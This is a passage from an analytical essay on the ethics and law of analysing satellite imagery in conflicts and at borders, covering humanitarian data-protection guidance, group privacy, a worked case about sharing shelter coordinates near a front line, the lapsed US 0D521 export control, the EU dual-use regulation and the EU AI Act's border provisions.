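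Evidence that the project helped is equally hard to find. In 2013 Raymond and colleagues concluded that it had drawn attention to the violence without prompting a timely or strong response from governments. They thought its reports may have carried less weight because the Enough Project openly opposed Sudan's government, and because officials could compare them with their own secret intelligence. Raymond later called the project "always an experiment, which in and of itself is problematic". The people living along the border had not agreed to take part in it.

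Lichtman and Nair (2015), in *Humanitarian Uses of Drones and Satellite Imagery Analysis*, noted that the project had no precedent and broke no international law, since the satellites never entered Sudan's airspace. They asked when it is right to act on incomplete evidence if nobody can predict the consequences. After leaving the project, the Harvard team set up a research programme to write the standards it had lacked.

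### What the Red Cross handbook recommends

The most detailed guidance comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works on both sides of wars and depends on each side's trust. The third edition of its data protection handbook came out in October 2024. The chapter on drones, *Drones/UAVs and remote sensing* (Marelli, 2024), adds that the same considerations could apply to satellites but does not work through that case. An analyst therefore has to adapt each rule, and some of them fit satellites poorly.

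Data-protection law requires an organisation that handles personal data to have a legal basis, meaning an accepted reason for doing so. Marelli lists six: someone's vital interest, the public interest, consent, the organisation's legitimate interest, a contract and a legal obligation.

Consent is the most familiar of these, but Marelli considers it generally unrealistic. People who cannot leave the area a drone is surveying are not free to refuse, and people who need aid may not feel free to. Reaching everyone would also be almost impossible. Community leaders cannot consent on behalf of others under data-protection law, and approving a flight may put the leaders in danger. Marelli imagines a drone accidentally photographing a crime, and the criminals then punishing the leaders who agreed to the flight. Consent is even less realistic for satellites, because nobody on the ground can tell when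 one is taking a picture.

Vital interest covers processing that protects someone's life, health or safety. Searching for a missing person would very probably qualify, but mapping an area without a specific emergency probably would not. Public interest suits organisations with a mandate in national or international law, such as the UN refugee agency. A university lab or small charity usually has no such mandate, so outside an emergency it would have to rely on legitimate interest. Marelli doubts that this is enough when the people affected can neither learn about the processing nor object to it. If shelter maps counted as personal data, an independent monitor would therefore have a weaker legal position than a UN agency doing the same work.

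An organisation must also state its purpose in advance and reuse the data only for compatible purposes. Health workers planning vaccinations could reasonably use a shelter count that an agency made for water deliveries, but border police planning a patrol could not. The rule works only to the extent that the organisation controls its data. Marelli's own list of humanitarian uses for drones includes locating and following displaced people and modelling crowds at protests, both of which a police force might also want to do.

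Data minimisation means collecting no more than the purpose requires. Drone operators can fly higher, change the camera angle or blur faces automatically. Users of satellite images cannot change the satellite's height, and a 30 cm image contains no faces to blur, but they can order fewer dates, a smaller area or a coarser image. Another chapter of the handbook, *Basic principles of data protection*, recommends the least intrusive measure available, which for a large camp might be a free 10-metre image. But coarser pixels give little protection when mapping shelters, because a 50 cm image fixes a tent's position almost as precisely as a 30 cm one. The location is the sensitive information, and water drivers need it too.

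Marelli wants organisations to delete personal data once the data have served their purpose, or to archive them securely if there is a reason to keep them. Deleting a satellite image achieves less than deleting drone footage, because the supplier keeps the original and only the group's analysis is lost. That analysis may be valuable later, so investigators would usually need the exception for archiving. The judges, for example, used a 2018 count of burned Rohingya villages eight years after it was made.

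The advice on security and sharing applies best to satellite images. Marelli recommends encrypting images in storage and in transit, and considering what would happen if someone captured a device holding them. Organisations should ask whether a partner needs the images or only the conclusions. If volunteers help to search images, the organisation should vet and train them, have them sign a confidentiality agreement, log their work and keep the material within the group. Organisations should assess the risks before collecting anything, using a template prepared in advance so that the paperwork doesn't delay an emergency response.

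Transparency causes a different problem. Drone operators can put their logo on the aircraft and announce flights on local radio, but a charity that announced it was using satellite images to count shelters near a front line would also tell an attacker that the shelters were there.

### Harm to people whom nobody can identify

Marelli writes that data from drones tracking the movements of displaced people can put those people at risk if someone with bad intentions gets hold of it, even when nobody can be identified individually. He therefore asks organisations to protect such data, although this risk goes beyond privacy as most laws define it.

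Data-protection law mostly does not cover group harm. It applies to personal data, meaning information about a person who is identified or can be identified. A list of the coordinates of 300 tents contains no names, and the satellite images behind it show no faces. The law's requirements for a legal basis, a stated purpose and a deletion date therefore usually do not apply to the list, although publishing it could get everyone in the tents killed.

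Whether a satellite image is personal data can depend on what other information is available. A picture of an isolated farmhouse may well be personal data if everyone in the district knows who lives there. Combining a camp's location with phone records can reveal the names of people staying there. The same coordinates could therefore arguably be personal data for a police force with access to those records but not for a charity without it.

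In *Open Data, Data Protection, and Group Privacy*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi calls European law atomistic and traces the gap to its drafters' assumption that protecting each member of a group separately would protect the group. This approach works for a leaked medical file but fails for a camp, because an attacker with a mortar needs only the camp's position, not anyone's name.

A chapter in *Group Privacy*, edited by Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot (2017), explains why a right to group privacy would not be an adequate remedy. Someone has to be able to exercise the right. A trade union or a recognised people can do so through its representatives, but families who happened to pitch tents in the same field have no legal personality and no spokesman. They may not think of themselves as a group until an analyst draws a line round them. The chapter therefore recommends restricting the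 most dangerous uses of data, whoever the data describe. International law does protect some groups as groups, most famously in the Genocide Convention, but the Convention concerns attempts to destroy them and does not regulate who may hold a map of them.

In another chapter, Raymond calls the missing category demographically identifiable information, meaning data that can be used to single out a group. He argues that relief and human rights organisations focus on hiding names and obtaining consent, and so overlook the risk to groups and the growing number of cases in which they collect data remotely and cannot ask for consent.

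### The Signal Code, the UN and UNICEF

Raymond and his Harvard colleagues, including Greenwood and Howarth, tried to fill the gap with *The Signal Code*, published in January 2017. They derive five rights from existing human rights law: to information in a crisis, to protection from harm caused by data, to privacy and security, to some control over one's data, and to correction and redress. They extend several of these to groups. The right to protection explicitly covers the danger that data may make it easier to target a population for attack. Where individual consent is impossible, they ask organisations to seek "informed participation" by telling the population how data about it will be used and inviting its views. They also include protection from experiments without consent, a concern relevant to the Satellite Sentinel Project, which Raymond formerly directed.

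The Code is weakest when its rights conflict, because it names the considerations without ranking them. Greenwood and colleagues treat information as a need on a par with food and water, and insist that nobody may use one right to limit another. But an alert that helps residents flee may also help a gunner find them, and the analyst who holds it has to decide which right comes first.

UN guidance is more procedural. The Inter-Agency Standing Committee, which brings together UN agencies and other large relief organisations, endorsed its *Operational Guidance on Data Responsibility* in 2021 and revised it in 2023. The revision drew on a survey of 125 practitioners in more than 50 countries (IASC, 2023). The guidance covers both personal and non-personal data, so it applies to a map of tents whether or not the map identifies anyone.

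OCHA wrote its own guidelines to put this into practice. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Revised OCHA Data Responsibility Guidelines* describes the latest edition, from January 2025. The guidelines set a minimum standard for OCHA and cover the data it manages and the data partners handle in activities it coordinates. The new edition also includes instructions for OCHA staff on complying with the data-protection policy that the UN Secretariat adopted in 2024. Earlier editions introduced a system for classifying information by sensitivity, so a country team can decide in advance that camp coordinates in a war zone are confidential and flood maps are public. OCHA's *Towards enhanced data responsibility in humanitarian action* reports that the humanitarian leadership in Somalia included such a classification in an information-sharing agreement.

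In 2018 UNICEF, the UN children's agency, published a working paper on the ethics of geospatial data. The paper pays particular attention to stigma and discrimination against people because of where they live, and includes a checklist for staff planning a study. A child in a mapped slum may suffer from its reputation years after the research ends, a harm that a rule about front lines would miss. In a separate brief on group data, UNICEF (2020) points out that the risks depend on the kind of group, including whether its members know they belong to it.

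| Guidance | Intended users | Advice on data about groups | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Cross handbook, 2024 | Humanitarian organisations | Protect it even if nobody is identifiable | Recommendation |
| Signal Code, 2017 | Anyone handling information in a crisis | Seek the population's views and avoid helping attackers | Proposal |
| OCHA guidelines, 2025 | OCHA, and partners in work it coordinates | Manage non-personal data according to its sensitivity | Minimum standard inside OCHA |
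| UNICEF paper, 2018 | People producing evidence for aid and development | Consider stigma attached to places | Advice and a checklist |

### Three hundred shelters near a front line

Suppose an analyst at a small charity finds 300 new shelters in an image from this morning. The shelters are beside a village 6 km from the front line between a government army and a rebel militia. At five people per shelter, they house about 1,500 people, who need 22,500 litres of water a day. The charity has no staff nearby and no water trucks.

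In 2016 Raymond and colleagues proposed four steps for such decisions. The analyst first considers the context, meaning who would benefit from the map and which detail an attacker would need. She then lists the data the charity holds (here the image, 300 coordinates, a count and some notes) and who can open each file. Next she considers possible harms, such as someone combining the map with phone records or mistaking the rows of tents for a barracks. Finally, she chooses safeguards.

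The Red Cross rules raise few obstacles to using the image. Even if it counted as personal data, the residents' vital interest in water would justify the work, and the image would be used only for relief. The Signal Code adds the easily skipped step of asking residents whether they want aid agencies to know where they are. A local volunteer may be able to ask some of them. If they are hiding from the army, and the only water trucks travel under army escort, they may prefer to carry water from a stream.

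The added risk from a map depends on what the attacker could find without it. The shelters could be anywhere in a strip 200 km long and 20 km wide, an area of 4,000 square kilometres. An analyst who covers 100 square kilometres an hour would need 40 hours to search it. An army with five analysts could finish in a day, and an army with a good detector could finish sooner, so the map would save either very little time. A militia with no analysts and no money for images would gain much more from the map, unless people in the village had already told it about the camp.

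If the charity published the full map today, it would reach every relief agency at once, including ones the charity has never heard of. It might also make an attack harder to excuse, because neither side could claim to have mistaken the tents for a barracks. But the militia would have the map too, and the charity could not take it back.

Delaying the release of coordinates protects ships and convoys because they move. Tents may stay in the same field for months, so a two-week delay could leave the residents thirsty and still give an attacker their correct position. Instead of waiting a fixed number of days, the charity should release the coordinates when the families have left or the front has moved away. Its analysts can check for either in later images.

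Cropping the coordinates out of a published picture doesn't reliably hide the location, because a patient reader can match the bend of a road and the shape of the fields to a free map. For this reason, the Satellite Sentinel team never completely trusted its edited images. The charity would do better to publish no picture and give only the count for a large area. One analyst needs about an hour to search 100 square kilometres, so naming a square 10 km on each side would protect the camp for about that long against someone with images of it. Naming a district of 5,000 square kilometres would raise this to 50 hours, but an attacker would still learn from the count that there is something to look for.

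The charity could share the location privately with people who can use it, for example by sending the coordinates and the count, without the image, to one agency that runs water trucks in the area. The risk of a leak rises quickly with the number of recipients. If each has a 2% chance of leaking the location, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with five recipients and about 45% with a mailing list of 30. A private warning can also fail to prompt action, as Raymond's briefings to British officials about El Fasher did, so the charity should agree with the agency on a date by which it will act or say that it cannot.

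If the analyst withholds the map from everyone, she avoids a leak but leaves 1,500 people without help they might have had. She is responsible for that outcome too, even though nobody will blame her for it.

Much of the disagreement about such cases comes from comparing publication with silence and overlooking private sharing. Publishing is better than sharing privately only if the additional lives it would save outnumber the deaths expected from the added risk of an attack. If an attack would kill 60 people and publishing would save one more life than a quiet message to the water agency, publishing must raise the chance of an attack by less than 1 in 60, or about 1.7 percentage points. Nobody can estimate the added risk that precisely, and the Satellite Sentinel team could not even tell whether its effect was positive or negative.

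The charity should therefore send the coordinates to the water agency, publish the count for the district if donors need it, and keep the image and its notes as possible evidence. Raymond and colleagues also recommend deciding in advance what would stop a project, which they call a "red button" moment. In this case, the trigger might be a report that soldiers had searched the agency's office.

Different facts would change the answer. If no agency could reach the camp, private sharing would save nobody and B would rise. If an armoured column were an hour away, a public alert might be the only warning to reach residents in time. If the army had already been shelling the camp for a week, it would learn nothing new from the map, and the case for publishing evidence of the attack would be strong.

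### The cost of keeping images secret

Critics can argue that this caution protects attackers rather than their victims, because attackers often know where their victims are, while the public, the courts and foreign governments do not. Raymond told AFP that aerial images were the only way to monitor what was happening in El Fasher, and a rule that kept all recent images of besieged civilians private would have hidden the siege. Secrecy also makes analysts' mistakes harder to correct, because outsiders who cannot see an image cannot tell that a herd of cattle has been mislabelled as infantry.

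Missing data can also lead to deaths. The Berkman Klein Center's *How the Networked Age is Changing Humanitarian Disasters* summarises a talk in which Raymond described how people used mobile phones to ask for help after Hurricane Katrina, so white communities, where phones were more common, received more aid. If a charity leaves a camp off the map to protect it, the camp may likewise drop out of the aid plan. Missing data does more harm when money is short, and Scoop's *Aid Data Critical To Crisis Response Threatened By Funding Cuts* (2025) reports OCHA's warning that budget cuts are already damaging the data on which aid depends.

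Relief and accountability seldom require releasing the same information in the same way. A water agency needs today's coordinates but doesn't need them made public. A court needs the image and a record of how the analyst handled it, but it can wait years for them. Journalists and governments usually need to know that an attack has happened and roughly where, and a report on a village that has already burned gives its attackers little new information. The Yale lab took this approach in El Nahud in November 2026, when it confirmed the bombardment but withheld the images and exact positions.

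This reply does not cover warnings, which help only if they reach the people in danger in time. It also relies on the good faith of whoever withholds an image. An agency that fears losing its permit to work in a country can withhold an embarrassing image and claim that it is protecting people. Groups could limit this by recording the reason for each refusal, setting a date to reconsider it, and letting an outside expert inspect the image under a confidentiality agreement.

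### What is binding, and who checks

Little of this guidance has legal force. The ICRC describes its handbook as suggesting how organisations should apply data-protection principles, and the Signal Code was presented as the start of a debate. European data-protection law binds charities based in the EU, and regulators can fine them, but only for how they handle personal data. UN agencies and the ICRC have legal immunities that generally keep national regulators out, so they supervise themselves. The ICRC has an independent commission that hears complaints from people about how their personal data is used, but a list of tents would probably fall outside its remit because it would not count as personal data.

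The inter-agency guidance covers the tents but only makes recommendations. According to the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *IASC Operational Guidance on Data Responsibility in Humanitarian Action*, the Data Responsibility Working Group helps to monitor progress. Its co-chairs are OCHA, the UN refugee and migration agencies and the Danish Refugee Council, all of which handle such data themselves. The group keeps a public list of examples and invites organisations to send in more. This is a reasonable way to spread good practice, but an organisation that had leaked a map would be unlikely to report the leak.

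Between 2021 and 2023, OCHA and its partners used the guidance to improve their handling of data in at least 20 relief operations, from Afghanistan to Ukraine, according to the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Revised IASC Operational Guidance on Data Responsibility in Humanitarian Action*. The *Syrian Arab Republic Information Sharing Protocol* (2025) cites the guidance and sets out how relief organisations working in Syria should exchange data. It is hard to tell how closely organisations follow the guidance, because neither the count of operations nor the text of the protocol shows how many staff follow the rules.

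Donors could do more than any of these bodies, because they can require grant recipients to assess risks and record who received each map. Those conditions would not bind a newspaper, a border agency or a hobbyist using software that detects shelters. Greenwood and colleagues argue that people have a right to redress when data about them cause harm, but they set up no body to provide it. If a militia used a leaked map to shell the 300 shelters, no data-protection regulator would have a clear duty to find out who leaked it.

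## Whether export controls and AI law can limit harmful use

Data-protection guidance mostly influences organisations that already want to be careful. Governments can also require a licence to export image-analysis software, bar sales to particular buyers, or regulate how public bodies use it at home. The United States once tried the most direct of these measures, an export control specifically on software that finds objects in satellite images.

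### The American control on image-analysis software

On 6 January 2020, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began controlling exports of some geospatial imagery software under *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020). The rule classified the software as 0D521 and required a licence to send it to any country except Canada. The only exception was for exports by or to a US government agency. Officials judged licence applications case by case. Akin Gump's *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control on a Type of Machine Learning* (2020), a law firm's commentary, calls this the first dual-use export control aimed explicitly at a kind of AI software.

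The rule covered only programs specially designed for training a deep convolutional neural network, a type of network that slides small filters across an image. A program also had to have all four of these features:

- an interface in which the user marks an object, such as a vehicle or a house, in images and point clouds (sets of measured points in space), to give the program examples of what to look for and what to ignore
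- a step that makes the examples of the object more alike, by adjusting their scale, colour and rotation
- training of the network on both kinds of example
- a search that finds the object in new images by matching its rotational pattern with that of the examples

An object seen from above can face any direction, and a truck facing north produces a different pattern of pixels from the same truck facing east. To learn trucks at every heading in steps of 10 degrees, a program needs examples of 36 headings. If it first rotates every example to face the same way, it needs examples of only one heading, and can then try that pattern at each angle in a new image. This lets an analyst train a detector with a few dozen examples, which may be why the government cared about rotation.

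The description is so specific that it seems to describe a single product. Akin Gump, a law firm, explains that such controls usually begin when a company asks the government how to classify something it wants to export. Squire Patton Boggs (2020), another law firm, infers that this control began the same way.

Lawyers disagreed about how much the rule covered. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. imposes strict export controls on certain artificial intelligence software* (2020) describes its scope as "highly circumscribed". Akin Gump thought it could be quite broad, because the rule defined neither "geospatial" nor "rotational pattern". If matching a rotational pattern only means recognising an object from different angles, most image-recognition software does it. The rule stayed narrow in practice because it covered only programs with all four features, but a developer whose program clearly had three would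 have needed a lawyer to decide about the fourth.

The rule was strict for those it covered. Akin Gump notes that showing the source code to a foreign colleague inside the United States also needed a licence, even if the colleague had written the program, unless they were Canadian or had permanent residence or similar protection. In a notice titled *Issuance of Export Control Regulations Related to a Type of Artificial Intelligence*, Berkeley Lab, an American research laboratory, asked staff who knew of such software there to contact the export office.

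### How the control lapsed

The 0D521 classification expired after a year unless the government extended it, which it could do twice if it also asked other countries to adopt the same control. The government made that request to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agree on which arms and dual-use items to control and then restrict their export under their own laws. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), the pandemic kept the group from formally convening in 2020 and left too little time for the proposal in 2021. The Bureau extended the control both times, the second time to 6 January 2023. The software would then fall to EAR99, the lowest level of American export control, unless the government moved it to a permanent classification or a senior official found that a further extension served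 national security or foreign policy.

That official would have had to publish the extension, and the public table of these controls shows none. An unofficial copy of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, checked on 25 June 2026, still gives 6 January 2023 as the date the software drops to EAR99, and it records no amendment after January 2022. The entry's presence in the table does not mean that the control is still in force, because the table also lists an epoxy whose own date passed in November 2016. An American company can therefore now send such software to most of the world without a licence. It still needs one for embargoed countries, for buyers on government blacklists and for certain weapons-related and military uses.

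### Testing a current model against the four features

Even in force, the rule would not have covered most of the tools people now use to find tents and boats. One example is DINOv3, a family of image models that Meta released in August 2025. One version learned from about 493 million unlabeled satellite image tiles with 60 cm pixels. It has none of the rule's four features. It has no interface for marking objects, did not learn from positive and negative examples, and does not search by rotational pattern. It is also a transformer, which compares patches of an image with one another, rather than a convolutional network.

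A user who wants a tent detector has to add some of those features. She can outline a few hundred tents in QGIS, a free mapping program, and use a free training library to teach a small additional network to recognise them. The rule covered only products with all four features. QGIS supplies an interface and the library does the training, but neither has all four. She would also probably leave out the step that rotates every example to face the same way. Most developers instead add copies of each tent, rotated and recoloured at random, so that the network learns to ignore direction and colour. This adds variation to the examples, while the rule described software that removes it.

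American export rules also generally exempt software that its developer has published for anyone to obtain and pass on. A company that sold a program with all four features needed a licence for each foreign customer, but a university that put equivalent code on a public website needed no licence. The exemption protects the exchange of scientific work, and ending it would require the government to license the publication of code.

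Companies could also have sold the results without exporting the program. Akin Gump points out that the rule covered neither services nor the technology needed to develop or use the software. An American firm could have run the program on its own computers to search images on behalf of a foreign interior ministry, then emailed the ministry the coordinates, apparently without needing a licence under 0D521. The same gap would have let a relief agency run the program in New York and send a shelter map to Jordan.

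In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued an export control on model weights, the numbers inside a trained model. The rule applied only to unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and in May the department said it would not enforce the rule. A good graphics card performs roughly 10^19 calculations in a day, so training a model to detect shelters in satellite images on one card for a day would use about one ten-millionth as many calculations as the threshold.

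### What Wassenaar could add

If the Wassenaar states had accepted the American proposal, buyers could not simply have turned to a European supplier. This is the main argument for multilateral controls, which the Bureau itself prefers when practical. But van Daalen, van Hoboken and colleagues (2021), in *The new rules for export control of cyber-surveillance items in the EU*, a study for the Dutch foreign ministry, note that China and Israel, which both have strong surveillance industries, do not take part. Russia does, and any member can block a proposal because the group decides by consensus.

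SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, thought in 2024 that political divisions made even a control on services that track mobile phones unlikely in the near future. Wassenaar still took some decisions in 2025. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that in September the European Union added items to its own list to match these and the decisions of two similar groups. The additions it names concern chipmaking, advanced computing and industrial 3D printing. The article does not mention software for analysing satellite images.

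The EU has also tried to get round the deadlock. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), the Commission proposed in January 2024 to add items to the EU list when delays in the international groups hold up a decision, and has been moving forward on that proposal. This could in principle bring back something like 0D521 in Europe, but the drafters would face the same problem of describing a detector precisely enough to enforce the rule without describing only one product.

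### Whether the EU's surveillance rule covers satellite images

The European Union (2021) took a different approach in its regulation on dual-use exports, which considers the customer and the use as well as the product. Besides controlling listed items, the regulation covers surveillance tools that are not on the list. Under Article 5, an exporter needs a licence for such a tool if its government says the tool may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. An exporter that knows of such an intention must report it to the government, which then decides whether to require a licence.

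A tool counts only if its makers specially designed it for watching people covertly, and if it does this by gathering or analysing data "from information and telecommunication systems". The main examples in the regulation's preamble are tools that break into such systems or inspect the traffic passing through them, so the drafters evidently had spyware and network monitoring in mind.

Satellites fit the covert part of this definition very well. The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) describe surveillance as covert when people cannot objectively expect it, and so cannot leave or change their behaviour. People on the ground cannot tell when a satellite is photographing them. Street cameras are usually visible, which is SIPRI's explanation for why face-recognition software that uses them may fall outside the rule.

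The other parts of the definition are harder to satisfy. The guidelines exclude the surveillance of "objects, sites or machines as such", which seems to cover a detector that finds tents, boats or tyre tracks. They also exclude cameras that film people in public places, even at high resolution, because a camera does not collect its data from an information system. A satellite's camera also records light from the ground, so the exclusion should apply to it too. Van Daalen and colleagues had already concluded that the definition leaves out anything that does not gain its data "from" a system.

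There is a serious argument that software for analysing satellite images could meet this part of the definition. The guidelines accept that software which analyses stored camera images can count, and that a camera network working together with AI could count as a whole. Satellite images are also stored on servers, which are information systems. Van Daalen and colleagues recommend interpreting the rule in the light of European court rulings on surveillance, in which judges consider whether a tool can operate indiscriminately and process data automatically. Software that searches thousands of square kilometres does both. But nearly all software analyses stored data, so on this reading the word "from" would exclude almost nothing. The rest of the definition would still require a tool whose main purpose is watching people, which a general tent detector is not.

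A system built to help police follow individuals would probably meet the definition. If it combined satellite images of a camp with phone records to find the people who had moved on, it would be analysing data from a telecommunication system to watch people without their knowledge. Satellites that pick up radio signals also come closer to the definition than satellites that take pictures, because a satellite phone is part of a telecommunication system. But the rule applies to the export of equipment, software or technology, so a company that sold only a list of positions might not be covered.

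Article 5 would probably not apply if a European firm sold boat-detection software to a Libyan coast guard unit, because the software finds boats rather than people. The sale would easily meet the article's human rights conditions for control. The guidelines count arbitrary detention as internal repression and list a customer's ties to an abusive government as a warning sign, and the UN has documented the abuse of migrants in Libya. The regulation also lets governments control unlisted exports for military use in countries under an arms embargo, such as Libya. That provision would not apply either, because it defines military use mainly as building the item into weapons or using it to make them.

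Any EU country could close this gap on its own. Article 9 allows a government to require a licence for an unlisted dual-use item for reasons of public security or human rights, without showing that the item fits the definition of cyber-surveillance. The European Commission's *Information Note* (2026) lists the measures governments have adopted under this and other articles. SIPRI reports that Germany and Spain have used national lists to control systems that store surveillance data for the police. A country could legally adopt a rule on software sold to border forces for finding people on the move, but a company could avoid it by exporting from another EU country without one.

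### How governments have applied the EU rule

In 2024 EU governments received 320 applications to export surveillance items, according to the Commission's report. Almost three quarters were for equipment that intercepts telecommunications. Governments issued 293 licences and refused 13, about one in 24 decisions. In 2023 they issued 330 and refused 20.

These figures cannot show whether the controls are too lax, because companies that expect a refusal may not apply, and many of the licences may have been for police in countries with independent courts. Evidence about particular exports is more useful. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported in June that Bulgaria licensed surveillance exports between 2018 and 2023 to countries likely to use them for repression. Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026), published in May, argued that the EU as a whole was failing to stop such sales and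 called for stronger human rights checks, more refusals and proper reporting by governments.

SIPRI found in 2024 that governments had made little use of Article 5, probably because exporters did not understand it. Under the guidelines, an exporter is "aware" of an intended abuse only if it has positive knowledge of it, and a mere possibility is not enough. The exporter must also look into the matter and cannot stay ignorant on purpose. Still, if a border force says it wants software for search and rescue, the seller has little positive knowledge of any other use. Businesses had asked for worked examples, but the guidelines contain none.

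The European Commission is now evaluating the whole regulation, including Article 5. Its *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence* ran from 23 July to 15 October 2026. Better enforcement would matter a great deal for spyware, but it would do little about satellite images unless the evaluation also leads to a revised definition, or at least a worked example covering images taken from above.

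### Border control under the EU AI Act

Export rules do not apply to software that European agencies use themselves, but the EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, does. The few uses of AI it bans mostly concern biometrics, emotion recognition and the scoring of individuals, and satellite images don't record faces. The relevant provisions are those on high-risk systems, which the Act permits under conditions.

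The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities or EU agencies use in migration, asylum or border control to detect, recognise or identify "natural persons", with an exception for checking travel documents. Detecting a person does not require a name or face, so software that picks out people walking through a desert by their shadows or body heat is high-risk when a border agency uses it.

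It is unclear whether software that finds boats or camps is also high-risk. The entry literally concerns people, and a boat is an object. The exception for travel documents also suggests that the drafters were thinking of checkpoints more than of open sea. But an agency looks for an overloaded dinghy because of the people in it, and the reason given for the entry in the Act's preamble is that migrants are vulnerable and affected by the authorities' decisions. Camp detectors raise the same question, since border guards look for camps mainly because of the people in them.

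Whether the Act treats a system as high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, as stated in the supplier's instructions, sales material and technical documents. A ship detector sold for monitoring maritime traffic is probably not high-risk, but it would be much more likely to count as high-risk if the supplier advertised it for finding migrants. Frontex has described its surveillance service as detecting and tracking individuals, so it would struggle to argue that its software only finds objects. A supplier can also claim an exemption for software that only does preparatory work for a human assessment, but it must document its reasons.

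An agency that adapts a published model for border control can become responsible for the resulting system as if it had developed it. The Act exempts much free and open-source software, but not high-risk systems. Publishing a model therefore makes an export control on it ineffective, but a European border agency that uses the model must still comply with the Act. The Act also distinguishes between users, which 0D521 did not. The same shelter detector can be high-risk when a border agency uses it and unregulated when a charity does, because a charity is not a public authority controlling a border.

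One limit on what the Act achieves for migrants is that it does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. It therefore does not cover a navy's own detector, though it should cover one that a navy shares with the border police. Governments may be tempted to call border surveillance a matter of national security, although the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that merely invoking national security does not take a measure outside EU law. Amnesty International wants laws on these technologies to have no blanket exemptions for military or security uses.

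Secrecy also limits what AI law can do. Suppliers and public users of high-risk systems must register them in an EU database, but the public cannot see the entries for border control. Amnesty International asks for a public database showing where and how authorities use such systems. Without one, journalists will find it hard to learn which detectors Frontex uses, or whether it considers them high-risk.

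The European Parliament wanted the list of high-risk systems to include software that predicts migration movements, but the final text left it out. A program that counts vehicles and shelters near the Libyan coast to predict the next week's departures would probably not be covered, because it identifies nobody. Amnesty International wants governments to ban predictions of where irregular migration will occur, because such predictions help other countries stop people before they can seek asylum.

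Border agencies also have time before the duties apply. These were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, and by spring 2026 both Parliament and the Council had backed 2 December 2027. Public authorities have until August 2030 to bring older systems into line.

Once these duties apply, they would produce useful information. A supplier has to state how accurate its system is and test it on suitable data, so a buyer could ask for recall and precision on rubber boats in quiet waters. The user has to keep the system's logs for at least six months and assign trained people to oversee it. A public body also has to assess the effect on fundamental rights, including which groups the system is likely to affect. This assessment comes closer to recognising group harm than data-protection law does.

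None of these duties governs what Frontex does with a correct detection. The agency could use a carefully tested, properly supervised boat detector and still send the boat's position only to Tripoli. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU agencies' use of AI, can fine them up to €750,000 for breaking the high-risk rules. That is less than 0.1% of Frontex's yearly budget of about €1 billion, so a public finding against the agency would probably matter more to it than the fine.

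The Act also mainly covers the European market. It can apply to a foreign supplier whose system's results are used in the EU, but a European company that sells a detector only to a government outside the EU does not place it on the EU market. The final law does not stop European companies from exporting the kinds of AI it bans in the EU, although Parliament wanted it to. The export rules are supposed to cover such sales, but a boat detector probably falls outside those too.

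The table applies the three laws to some typical products.

| Product | US 0D521, 2020–2023 | EU export rule, Article 5 | EU AI Act, when a border agency uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A satellite image | No | No | No, it is not an AI system |
| Software that finds tents or boats | Only with all four features | Probably not | Unclear, depends on stated purpose |
| Software that finds people on foot | Only with all four features | Doubtful | High-risk |
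| A system combining images with phone records to follow people | Only with all four features | Probably | High-risk |
| A published pretrained model | No | Very unlikely | Once the agency builds a high-risk system with it |

### Model licences that forbid surveillance

A developer can also restrict a model's use through its licence. BLOOM, a language model released by an international group of researchers in 2022, came with a licence that lists forbidden uses. One clause restricts its use in law enforcement, immigration and asylum processes, for example to predict that someone will commit a crime. Anyone who passes on the model or a modified version has to impose the same restrictions on the next user.

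Few of the models useful for satellite images have licences that restrict harmful use. Meta's original Segment Anything model and IBM and NASA's Prithvi came out under the Apache licence, which allows any use. DINOv3's licence forbids uses connected with warfare or espionage, but does not mention border control.

Where a model's licence restricts its use, only the developer is likely to enforce the restriction, and the developer first has to find out about the breach. A detector adapted from a restricted model produces a list of coordinates, and nothing in the list shows which model was used. A copyright claim from a foreign university is unlikely to deter a secret police force. Licences have more effect on companies that bid for public contracts, because these companies often have to promise that they hold the rights to everything in their product.

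A licence that bans "surveillance" could also deter a university from monitoring an army without restraining the army itself. The Yale lab's analysts identified armed groups' vehicles and followed their movements around El Fasher, which a cautious university lawyer might consider surveillance, or even a military use. A licence could avoid this problem by forbidding a specific result, such as locating people in order to detain or return them, though it would be no easier to enforce.

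Providers that run models on their own servers have more power to limit harmful use, since they can see requests and close accounts. But a relief worker and a border guard could send the same request to count tents, so the provider would have to know who the customer was.

### Controls on software, buyers and end use

The strongest objection to controlling the software is that it is already public, and a licence requirement cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The objection is weaker for complete systems. A coast guard that wants to find boats every day needs fresh images, a feed of ship broadcasts, software that compares the two, and someone to repair it. It usually buys these from companies under multi-year contracts. A government can require a licence for such a contract and withdraw it after abuses. Licensing would slow a poor country's coast guard more than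 it would slow China, which can build its own system, or a militia that needs only one old picture of a barracks.

Export controls on specific buyers avoid the problem of describing the software to be restricted. In October 2019 the United States put 28 Chinese bodies on a trade blacklist over abuses in Xinjiang, including the region's police and several companies that make surveillance cameras or face-recognition software. Such a listing applies to nearly all American goods and software, even the least sensitive, regardless of a product's features. Its weakness is that listed buyers can use intermediaries. Ukrainian officials suspected that Russia was ordering American satellite images through third parties, and passing on software is even easier than reordering images.

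Controls on end use target harm most directly, because they distinguish between using coordinates to deliver water and using them to plan a raid. They are also the hardest to check. A licensing officer in Europe has only the customer's written statement about what a patrol will do with the coordinates, and the customer has an incentive to say they are for rescue. A licence could require the customer to record each detection and what followed, and to let the exporting government inspect the records. Some border forces would refuse those terms and buy elsewhere, but others might accept them to get European software and support.

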